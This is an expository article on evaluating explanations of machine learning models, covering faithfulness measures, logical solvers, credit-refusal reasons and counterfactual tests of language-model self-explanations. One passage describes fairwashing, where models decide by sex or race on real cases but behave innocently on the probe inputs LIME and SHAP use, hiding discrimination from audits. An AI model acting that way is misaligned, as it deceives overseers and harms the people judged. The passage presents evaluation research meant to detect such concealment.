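# Automatic evaluation of explanations of machine learning models: faithfulness, consistency and logical checks

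## What explanations of a model's output are and which of their faults a machine can detect

A machine learning model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label, a question into an answer, or a loan application into a decision. Modern models do this with millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can simply read the reason for a particular output from those numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that supply an explanation, which is further information meant to show a person why the model produced its output. An explanation may give a reason that had nothing to do with the output, or it may contain sentences that cannot all be true. Computers can check for both faults, and using such checks to accept, reject or flag explanations before a person reviews them is called screening.

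Suppose a bank uses a model that refuses every application from certain postcodes, including 4411, and approves the rest. Nobody at the bank has noticed. An applicant from 4411 receives a refusal with this explanation: "Income is 25,000; the model refuses all incomes under 30,000; so the model refuses this application." The conclusion follows from the two statements before it, but income had no influence on the refusal. If the applicant found a better-paid job and reapplied from the same address, the model would refuse again.

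### The forms that explanations take

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. For the loan refusal, a correct attribution would give postcode 1, income 0 and age 0. When the input is a text, the features are its words or pieces of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes the attribution as a list of scores (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), one for each piece. Some methods obtain the scores by masking one piece at a time and recording how much the output changes. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each piece, or fit a simple model that imitates the original near a single input. The review *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) notes that different methods can give conflicting attributions for the same model and input.

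A rationale is a subset of the input, selected as the part that mattered, without scores. In a written loan application, it might be the words "resident in 4411".

A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an answer, for instance "I refused the application because the income is too low." A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer, as in "The income is 25,000. The minimum is 30,000. The income falls short. Answer: refuse."

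An explanation can influence a model's answer only if the model produces the explanation first. Sun describes systems that first produce an answer *y* from the input *x*, with probability *p*(*y* | *x*), and then an explanation *z* from both, with probability *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*), so the explanation can't influence the answer. With a chain of thought, the model produces the steps *r* first and then draws the answer from *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), so the steps can influence the answer, but they don't necessarily do so. A model may write sensible steps towards an answer that other features of the input had already made almost certain.

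Some explanations describe an internal part of the model instead of a single output. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which computes a number. A description of one neuron might read "active when the text mentions a postcode". This description covers the neuron's behaviour over all inputs, so it is a broader claim than a reason for one refusal.

### What can be right or wrong with them

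Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what made the model produce its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

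The income explanation is plausible, since banks do refuse people on low incomes, but counterfactual inputs show that it is unfaithful. A counterfactual input is a changed version of the original input, used to test whether the output changes. The model still refuses the applicant if the income rises to 60,000 and the postcode stays the same, but it approves the applicant if only the postcode changes, to an approved one, and the income stays at 25,000.

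Stability means that similar inputs, or repeated runs on one input, receive similar explanations. Consistency means the absence of contradiction, but the word is of little use unless one specifies whether that is within one explanation, between two explanations, or between an explanation and the model's answers. The literature uses these words loosely. Dembinsky and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity" and divide stability into "continuity" (similar inputs) and "consistency" (repeated runs), so their "consistency" does not mean the absence of contradiction.

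An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Logicians then say that the premises entail the conclusion. A valid argument can still have false premises. The income explanation is valid, but one of its premises is false, because the model approves many people with incomes under 30,000 who live elsewhere.

### How a solver tests an argument

On one standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, an argument is valid when there is no circumstance in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Such a circumstance is called a counterexample. A computer can search for one with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes them all true.

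Teaching material from the University of Rochester sets out the trick that turns a satisfiability test into a validity test, which is to negate the statement one wants to prove and look for a contradiction. For the income explanation, let *L* stand for "this income is under 30,000" and *R* for "the model refuses this application". The first sentence of the explanation gives *L*, the second gives *L* → *R* (if *L*, then *R*), and the third, the conclusion, is *R*. The solver receives the two premises and the opposite of the conclusion:

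*L*,  *L* → *R*,  not *R*

If *L* is false, the first formula fails. If *L* is true and *R* is false, the second fails, and if both are true, the third does. The set is therefore unsatisfiable, so the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false, and the argument is valid. A person can check two letters by hand, but each further letter doubles the number of assignments, and solvers use shortcuts that rule out large groups of them at once. Some solvers also handle arithmetic, and could derive the fact that 25,000 is less than 30,000 without being given it.

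If the second sentence is weakened to "the model refuses some incomes under 30,000", the solver finds values that make the whole set true: the model refuses another applicant, who earns 28,000, and approves this one. The set is therefore satisfiable, the argument is invalid, and those values are a counterexample.

An explanation that contradicts itself needs a separate test. If the premises cannot all be true, they can never be true while the conclusion is false, so by the definition above the argument counts as valid whatever its conclusion. A program that tests only for validity would accept it. A careful check therefore runs the solver twice, once on the premises alone to see whether they are consistent, and once on the premises with the negated conclusion.

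Solvers only accept logical formulas, so an explanation in English must first be translated into them. Doing this automatically is called autoformalisation. If the translation is wrong, the solver correctly checks a different argument from the one in the explanation.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Faithfulness and logic are separate matters, and the bank's model could come with an explanation in any of the four combinations.

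| | Consistent premises, valid argument | Contradictory premises or invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful: names the postcode** | "The postcode is 4411; the model refuses all applications from 4411; so the model refuses this application." | "The postcode is 4411; the model refuses all applications from 4411; the model approves some applications from 4411; so the model refuses this application." |
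| **Unfaithful: names the income** | "Income is 25,000; the model refuses all incomes under 30,000; so the model refuses this application." | "Income is 25,000; the model refuses some incomes under 30,000; so the model refuses this application." |

Tests that remove or change inputs can distinguish the upper row from the lower, and a solver can distinguish the left column from the right, but neither method can do both. The solver never runs the loan model, so it cannot detect that income is irrelevant. Changing the postcode and observing the output does not show whether the explanation's sentences are consistent with each other.

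The contradictory explanation at the top right counts as faithful here only because it names the input on which the refusal depended. One of its sentences is false, so a stricter measure that checked every sentence against the model's behaviour would give it a lower score. The explanation at the bottom right shows that true sentences about a model can still form a bad explanation of what it did. Both premises are true, since the income is 25,000 and the model does refuse some people who earn less than 30,000, namely those who live in the wrong place.

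### Why people do not check them all

The most obvious reason to evaluate explanations automatically is that a model in daily use can produce more of them than any staff could read carefully. Even in research, Sun notes, human evaluation takes so much time and money that researchers often evaluate only a small subset of the explanations this way, as a quality check.

People are also poor at this job, because a written explanation tends to make them accept the answer that comes with it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 participants predictions from the language model GPT-4o, such as whether a pupil would pass a class. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive written explanation. The explanations did not significantly change how often participants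 decided correctly. But participants followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis found that much of the increase with explanations came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations had no further effect, which suggests that ordinary fluent prose is enough to make people follow the AI more often.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder problems, from entrance exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which most of their participants could not solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 58.0% when they saw an argument for the answer written after the fact. That rise is small, and each group had only 25 people. The acceptance rate was 54.0% when participants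 saw the model's raw reasoning steps and 46.9% when they saw an explanation that argued both for and against the answer.

In the same experiment, participants rated the after-the-fact arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning steps. However, DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers, while a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments.

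Other evidence suggests that explanations can help people make decisions. In an experiment with questions from the American law-school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)* reports 72.5% correct decisions among participants who saw a language model's explanations, against 48.5% among those who saw only its predictions. Perhaps readers can check the steps of a short logic question more easily than those of an unfamiliar physics problem. Even so, the participants with explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

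### Evaluation with and without human subjects

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished evaluation with human subjects from evaluation without them, a distinction most later work has adopted. Evaluation with human subjects can use real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses with a model's help, or simplified tasks that lay people can do. In one simplified task, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. This measures simulatability, how well an observer given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Evaluation without human subjects uses a proxy, a formally defined quantity that a program can compute.

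Proxies are cheap and spare the researcher the approvals that experiments on people require, but choosing one is difficult. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies most appropriate where experiments with people had already shown that the type of model was understandable, and they left open which proxy suits which real application. Dembinsky and colleagues later found 362 publications that introduced or used automatic measures and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They still regard experiments with people as the gold standard for whether an explanation helps anyone. People are much less able to judge whether an explanation is faithful, which is a separate question.

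### The missing answer key

There is usually no answer key for checking whether an explanation is faithful. To write one, someone would have to know what made the model produce each output, and a person who knew that would not need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore concluded that neither human judgement nor human-written reference explanations should be used to measure faithfulness.

In the loan example, suppose the bank asked a hundred loan officers to underline whatever justified the refusal, then scored each explanation by its overlap with their underlining. Most officers would presumably underline the income. The false explanation would score high and the true one would score zero, because the officers would mark a good reason for refusing a loan, while the model had used a bad one. People also can't tell that an explanation is false just because it looks strange. Dembinsky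 and colleagues observe that if a heat map for a bird classifier highlights the sky, the viewer cannot tell whether the explanation is faulty or the model really does use the sky.

Measuring whether people make better decisions with an explanation does not show whether the explanation describes how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted words and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model worked.

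Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each of which rests on an assumption. One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified is that two models which always give the same outputs must reason in the same way. This is doubtful, because if everyone in the refused postcodes happened to earn under 30,000 and everyone elsewhere earned more, a postcode model and an income model would give the same output for every applicant. Stability tests rest on another assumption, that when a model gives similar inputs the same output, it reasons about them similarly. If two near-identical applicants from 4411 are refused, and one explanation gives the postcode as the reason while the other gives income, at least one explanation is faulty. But stable explanations can also be wrong. A method that gave income as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable and, for this model, always wrong.

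Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They asked instead for measures of how faithful a method is, which researchers could use to judge whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Testing these measures is called meta-evaluation. It is also difficult because researchers don't know the true reason for a model's output unless they built that reason into the model.

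## Removing the inputs that an explanation names

If an explanation names the inputs that led to an output, a program can remove those inputs and run the model again. A large change in the output is evidence for the explanation. The test doesn't need a correct explanation to compare against, and many automatic measures of faithfulness for attributions and rationales are versions of it. But researchers define removal in several ways, and the choice of definition can change which of two explanations scores as more faithful. That choice matters in consumer credit, where US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for a refusal.

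### The duty to explain a credit refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the principal reasons. Regulation B implements the Act. In its official interpretation of the regulation, the federal regulator CFPB requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

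By this standard, the bank whose model uses only postcodes could not lawfully cite an applicant's income as a reason for its decision, even if that sounded reasonable. It would also have to name the postcode, because a lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) identifies two purposes behind lenders' duty to explain their decisions, and a false reason defeats both. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve their applications or correct errors.

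The duty remained in force after a revision of Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the revision eliminated the "effects test", which covered policies that disproportionately harm a protected group, even unintentionally. Intentional discrimination, which is mainly what the notices deter, remains illegal.

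### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Shanklin and colleagues compare three existing measures that an auditor might apply to such reasons. Let *x* be the application and *s*(*x*) the model's score for the output being explained, here the probability of refusal.

Infidelity applies to attributions. It treats the attribution *φ* as a prediction: if the features change by the amounts *I*, the score should fall by *φ*·*I*, which is each feature's number multiplied by its change, summed over all features. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over many changes:

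infidelity = average over *I* of ( *φ*·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)] )²

Lower values are better. The other two measures apply to a rationale *R*:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low value means that the rationale alone keeps the model's score high. A high value is better for comprehensiveness, because the score should fall when the rationale is removed. Both measures use particular altered inputs, whereas some logical methods prove that the kept features determine the output whatever values the other features take.

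Suppose a refusal model uses three features. A and B are records of the same missed payment from two credit agencies, so they are redundant, and C is a large debt. The model gives these scores:

| Features present | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| C with either A or B | 0.9 |
| A, B or both, without C | 0.8 |
| C alone | 0.5 |

If the notice may name only one feature, the candidates include {A} and {C}:

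| Rationale | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| {C} | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |

Sufficiency favours {A} because the missed payment alone nearly accounts for the refusal. Comprehensiveness favours {C} because deleting one record of the missed payment changes nothing while the other remains. Both results are correct. If the bank refuses every application that scores above 0.85, paying off the debt would get this applicant approved and correcting record A would not, so {C} is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

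A rationale that names both records, {A, B}, would have a sufficiency of 0.1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4, at least as good as either one alone on both measures. But longer rationales have a built-in advantage, because a rationale that includes every feature always has a perfect sufficiency of 0, so comparisons are fair only between rationales of equal length.

Infidelity depends on which changes *I* the auditor tries. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.1) has an infidelity of 0, even though it gives the missed payment no influence. If the auditor also removes A and B together, the score falls by 0.4, but the attribution predicts no fall. The squared error for that change is 0.16, which raises the average over the four changes to 0.04.

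Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of the three measures. Their proof uses one model with four features and three candidate attributions, each of which comes first on a different measure.

### The three choices behind every such test

Shanklin and colleagues describe any test of this kind by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table shows six of them, including three that are used again in later experiments: AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), PGI (prediction gap on important features) and PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features).

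| Measure | Altered inputs | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any chosen set of changes | The score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale remains | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale is missing | The score falls | One comparison |
| AOPC | The highest-ranked features disappear step by step | The score falls early | Average |
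| PGI | Random noise on the highest-ranked features | The score moves, in either direction | Average |
| PGU | Random noise on all other features | The score stays put | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement would not make the measures agree, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness are different quantities, not noisy estimates of the same one. In the example of the missed payment, all the scores are exact and still disagree. Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to the explanations themselves. A rationale may mean "the output depends on these features" or "these features are enough for the output", and a list of features does not show which is meant. Someone has to decide what the explanation claims before anyone can test its accuracy, and they think the explanation's use should guide that decision.

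Their account covers only tests that leave the model fixed and change its inputs. They acknowledge that someone could instead take faithfulness to require that an explanation match the model's internal computation. The three choices would not settle which definition is right.

### Choosing the reasons at Wells Fargo

Shanklin and colleagues try out their account on a procedure for writing refusal notices that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, so that several measures of credit history become one factor. It then starts from a reference, the profile of an approved applicant, and switches the factors one by one to the refused applicant's values, recording how much each switch raises the score (the log-odds of default). The effect of a switch can depend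 on which factors have already been switched, so the procedure averages each factor's effect over all possible orders. This average is the factor's Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, contribution. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions.

The bank's researchers proposed this method for selecting reasons, but it also implies a measure of faithfulness, because it ranks every possible notice of a given length. Shanklin and colleagues worked out that measure. The evaluator makes copies of the application, setting a different group of factors to the reference values in each, and records how far the score fell and what share of the notice's factors was in the group. The measure is the correlation between these two quantities across the copies, with the groups weighted so that the resulting ranking of notices matches B-Shap's exactly.

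They find good reason to use a reference tied to the bank's standard for approval. A notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, so it should compare the applicant with someone who passed, preferably someone who only just passed. One of the example selection methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, but its published illustration uses a strong profile, with every feature at its favourable 75th percentile.

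The choice of comparison profile can change the reasons given in the notice. Suppose an applicant has a six-year credit history. The strong profile has fifteen years, while the borderline profile, which represents typical applicants who only just pass, also has six. Credit history may then be a principal reason for refusal when the applicant is compared with the strong profile, but its contribution is zero when the applicant is compared with the borderline profile, because the two values are the same.

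How to treat joint effects is unresolved. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments independently raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. B-Shap assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

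Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad and both are. Correcting one factor leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either. The missed payment with two records has this structure. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are a reason against B-Shap's division in some cases but do not determine what rule should replace it. They leave the other two choices, how to assess the responses and how to combine them, to future work.

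### Inputs unlike anything the model has seen

Replacing some of an applicant's values with those from a reference profile can produce an applicant who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year credit history. Deleting words from a sentence or painting over part of a photograph also creates unnatural inputs. Because the model was trained on natural inputs, its output on an unnatural one may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the loss of the removed feature.

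Removing a feature is difficult partly because a model usually needs a value for every feature, so a program has to fill in a substitute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the main options, which are to insert a fixed reference value, to average the model's output over values from a reference population, or to average only over values that fit the remaining features. The last option stays closest to real data, since it would never give the 20-year-old a 25-year history, but it requires first estimating which values occur together. The second and third options agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, and features of loan applicants rarely are.

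Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. Their image classifier recognised 76.68% of intact photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers on photographs with the same kind of damage, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the photographs therefore remained, and the original classifier had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

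### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues based their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), on this result. An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researcher then replaces the top-ranked fraction, say 30%, with an uninformative value, trains a model from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The more accuracy falls, the better the attribution method is judged to be. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each method and fraction to average out chance differences.

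One test of this idea used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and a ranking that deliberately put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so this worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until the twelve useless features were gone. On real photographs, the basic attribution methods tested did no better than picking pixels at random, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

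But retraining means that ROAR tests whether a new model can do without the removed features, not whether the original model relied on them. The new model's success depends largely on what else the data contain. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, describes ROAR as more an indicator of the dataset's key features. Suppose again that low incomes and refused postcodes coincide perfectly. If the bank deletes the postcodes and retrains, the new model can learn to refuse applicants with low incomes and so match all the old decisions. Accuracy does not fall, so an explanation that correctly named the postcode looks worthless.

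Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both that the retrained model is not the one being explained and that redundant features can hide each other's importance until all of them are removed. They recommended removing several different fractions of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. ROAR also evaluates an attribution method as a whole, so a bank can use it to help choose a method but not to screen an individual notice.

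ROAR can also give better results to attributions that contain less information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows this with an example equivalent to two coin flips, where the label is the result of the first flip. Each attribution marks one of the flips as important, and which one depends on the model. A fixed attribution that always marks the first flip contains no information about any model. But if it replaces the original attributions, ROAR removes the first flip every time, so no retrained model can recover the label and the fixed attribution gets the best possible result.

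Song and colleagues found a similar effect with photographs when they blurred attribution maps. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about it. Yet in 81 comparisons across three image collections, one kind of blur improved the ROAR result in 74 and another in 76. On ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently, the figures were 76 and 78. Blurred maps mark solid patches, and losing a patch destroys more of an image than losing scattered pixels. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the model, accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle.

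### How often the measures disagree

Experiments suggest that disagreement like that in the missed-payment example is common. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied reliability tests from psychology to removal measures, using 10,000 small images. It compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the model.

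They first tested whether a measure ranked the methods in the same order on different images. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in these tests was 0.48. A method that does well on average may therefore do badly on a particular image, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to accept or reject individual explanations.

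Different measures also disagreed about the same attributions. AOPC normally removes the most relevant pixels first, but it can also remove the least relevant first, and then a good attribution should keep the score high for longer. Tomsett and colleagues found that the two versions ranked the methods in opposite orders, and that the edge detector was among the best when the least relevant pixels were removed first. The top-ranked attribution method also changed depending on whether removed pixels were replaced with the average colour or with random colours. They tested only one model on one task, and presented the results as proof that such measures *can* be unreliable. They could not test whether any measure was right, because nobody knew the correct attributions. For written explanations, later researchers avoided this problem by planting the reasons in the model.

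The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also reports that ROAR, ROAD and two measures that delete or restore pixels step by step usually rank attribution methods differently. It describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution method that beat leading ones on existing measures.

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested SHAP and LIME, the two attribution methods that researchers use most often on tabular data. SHAP averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features, as B-Shap does. LIME generates artificial inputs near the original and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Spieker and colleagues shifted one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction moved as the attribution implied. For models that predict Californian house prices, shifting the top-ranked feature moved the prediction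 no more than shifting the bottom-ranked one in 6% of cases. For models that predict wine quality from eleven correlated chemical measurements, this happened in 26% of cases with SHAP and 20% with LIME.

The sizes of the attributions were less reliable than their order. If one feature has twice the attribution of another, shifting it should move the prediction about twice as far, but it did not in 33% to 70% of cases. Between 26% and 33% of the features that the methods labelled irrelevant still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation. Spieker and colleagues caution that a failed check does not prove the attribution wrong, because a feature may matter only in combination with others, and shifting it alone would not reveal this.

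*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP, LIME and a simple removal method on 32 datasets. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the dataset, and models that predicted better did not always have better explanations. A bank therefore can't assume that an accurate model has faithful explanations, or that a method that did well on another lender's data will do well on the bank's own data.

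### Testing explanations on real inputs only

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to any measure that removes inputs or adds noise to them. They argue that an explanation of what a model does with real inputs should not be scored by what the model does with artificial ones. They also point out that such measures are circular when they favour methods that share their assumptions. LIME, for example, chooses the attribution that best predicts the model's outputs on artificial inputs near the original, and measures such as PGI score attributions on similar inputs.

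Their alternative, AXE, never alters an input. It takes the few features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar to the original on those features alone, and predicts the model's output on the original from its outputs on those cases. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct across the dataset.

If an explanation for the applicant from postcode 4411 names the postcode, AXE compares the applicant with others from 4411. The model refused them all, so AXE correctly predicts a refusal. If the explanation names the income instead, AXE compares the applicant with people who earn about 25,000. If most of them live elsewhere and got their loans, AXE wrongly predicts an approval, and the false explanation scores lower.

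Rawal and colleagues used a simple artificial model to show an advantage of AXE over PGI. The model's output depends only on whether feature 1 is above zero, and feature 1 is 2 in the input being explained. Small amounts of noise never push feature 1 below zero, so PGI is 0 whether the explanation names feature 1 or the irrelevant feature 2. Large amounts of noise do, but they tend to produce inputs unlike the data. AXE scored the correct explanation at about 1.0 and the wrong one at about 0.5, and the correct one scored higher regardless of how many neighbours AXE used.

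Rawal and colleagues' main experiment concerned fairwashing, the use of explanations to hide unfair decisions. They used an existing attack that produces models which decide real cases by a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but use a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The attribution then names the harmless feature. They built ten such models from three datasets, one on credit and two on crime. For each model they wrote correct explanations, which named the protected attribute, and incorrect ones, which named a harmless feature. A good measure should score the correct explanations higher.

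AXE scored the correct explanations above the decoys for all ten models, while PGI failed to do so for three and PGU for seven. For one credit model, PGI gave the correct explanations 0.032 and the decoys 0.148, while AXE gave them 1.000 and 0.680. This supports the criticism that PGI and PGU are circular, since models designed to fool LIME and SHAP also fooled these measures, which rely on similar artificial inputs. An auditor who suspects a lender of hiding something should not depend on PGI or PGU alone.

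However, the experiment favoured AXE because each model used a single feature and the decoys were much worse at predicting its decisions. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, but a feature can predict the output without influencing it. If low incomes and refused postcodes always occurred together, an applicant's nearest neighbours by income would all have received the same decision as the applicant, and the false income explanation would get a perfect score. The error would go undetected because the data would contain no applicant with a high income and a refused postcode.

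## Using an explanation to predict the model's answers to changed inputs

If an explanation is true of a model, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to changed, or counterfactual, inputs. In the loan example, if the same applicant's income were 60,000, a reader who relies on the income explanation would expect approval, while a reader who relies on the postcode explanation would correctly predict another refusal. Researchers call this test counterfactual simulatability.

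Like the tests that remove features, this test does not require knowing the correct explanation in advance. It also works for free-text explanations, whereas measures such as comprehensiveness need a list of features. But it needs an observer to make the predictions, and the score depends on how well the observer could have predicted the answers without the explanation.

Two studies used language models as observers and got different results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that the self-explanations of all 18 language models they tested helped observers on average. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no benefit from ordinary self-explanations or from three tools that inspect a model's internal workings.

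### Measuring how much an explanation helps

Mayne and colleagues test the self-explanations of one model, the reference model, with the help of another, the predictor:

1. The reference model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A program selects a counterfactual input, such as a similar patient of a different age.
3. The predictor guesses the reference model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Both times it sees the original question and answer.
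4. The reference model answers the question about the new patient, which shows whether each guess was right.

Over many such pairs, the predictor has one accuracy without explanations and another with them. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30. An NSG of 1 means the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they make predictions worse. NSG is more sensitive when the starting accuracy is high, because the gain is divided by the room for improvement. The same rise of 0.09 from 0.90 would give an NSG of 0.90.

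The result also depends on the choice of counterfactual inputs. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method, which changes one feature at a time, to breast cancer records. It produced an impossible patient, a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after 40. They therefore mostly used existing records that differ from the original in at most two features.

The seven datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, personal income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each contributed 1,000 pairs of questions. The 18 reference models ranged from small open models to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results are averages over five predictors.

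NSG was positive for every reference model, from 11.0% for the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. The smallest models gave the least helpful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models did not reliably give more helpful ones.

NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse (NSG was −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B).

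Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for two models by asking the same questions repeatedly. A predictor that always guessed the model's most common answer to each question would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations achieved about 35% for both models, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

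### Explanations from other models

An explanation might improve predictions without describing the model's own reasons, because any sensible discussion of the case could help the predictor. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. If self-explanations contain nothing specific to the model that wrote them, the replacements should improve predictions as much.

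Explanations from other models worked almost as well, producing about nine tenths of the gain from self-explanations. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The advantage of self-explanations ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5 and was statistically significant for all five families.

One case shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had only recently joined, and Sonnet 4.5's emphasised her low salary and junior position for her age and education. In the counterfactual version, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's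 new answer when they had that model's own explanation, but not when they had the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, which an outside observer of their answers lacks. A more modest interpretation is that a model that has learned to associate short service with resignation may express that association in its explanations and follow it in its answers. The explanation would then help predict the model's answers by revealing its general tendencies, even if the model had no access to how it produced this particular answer.

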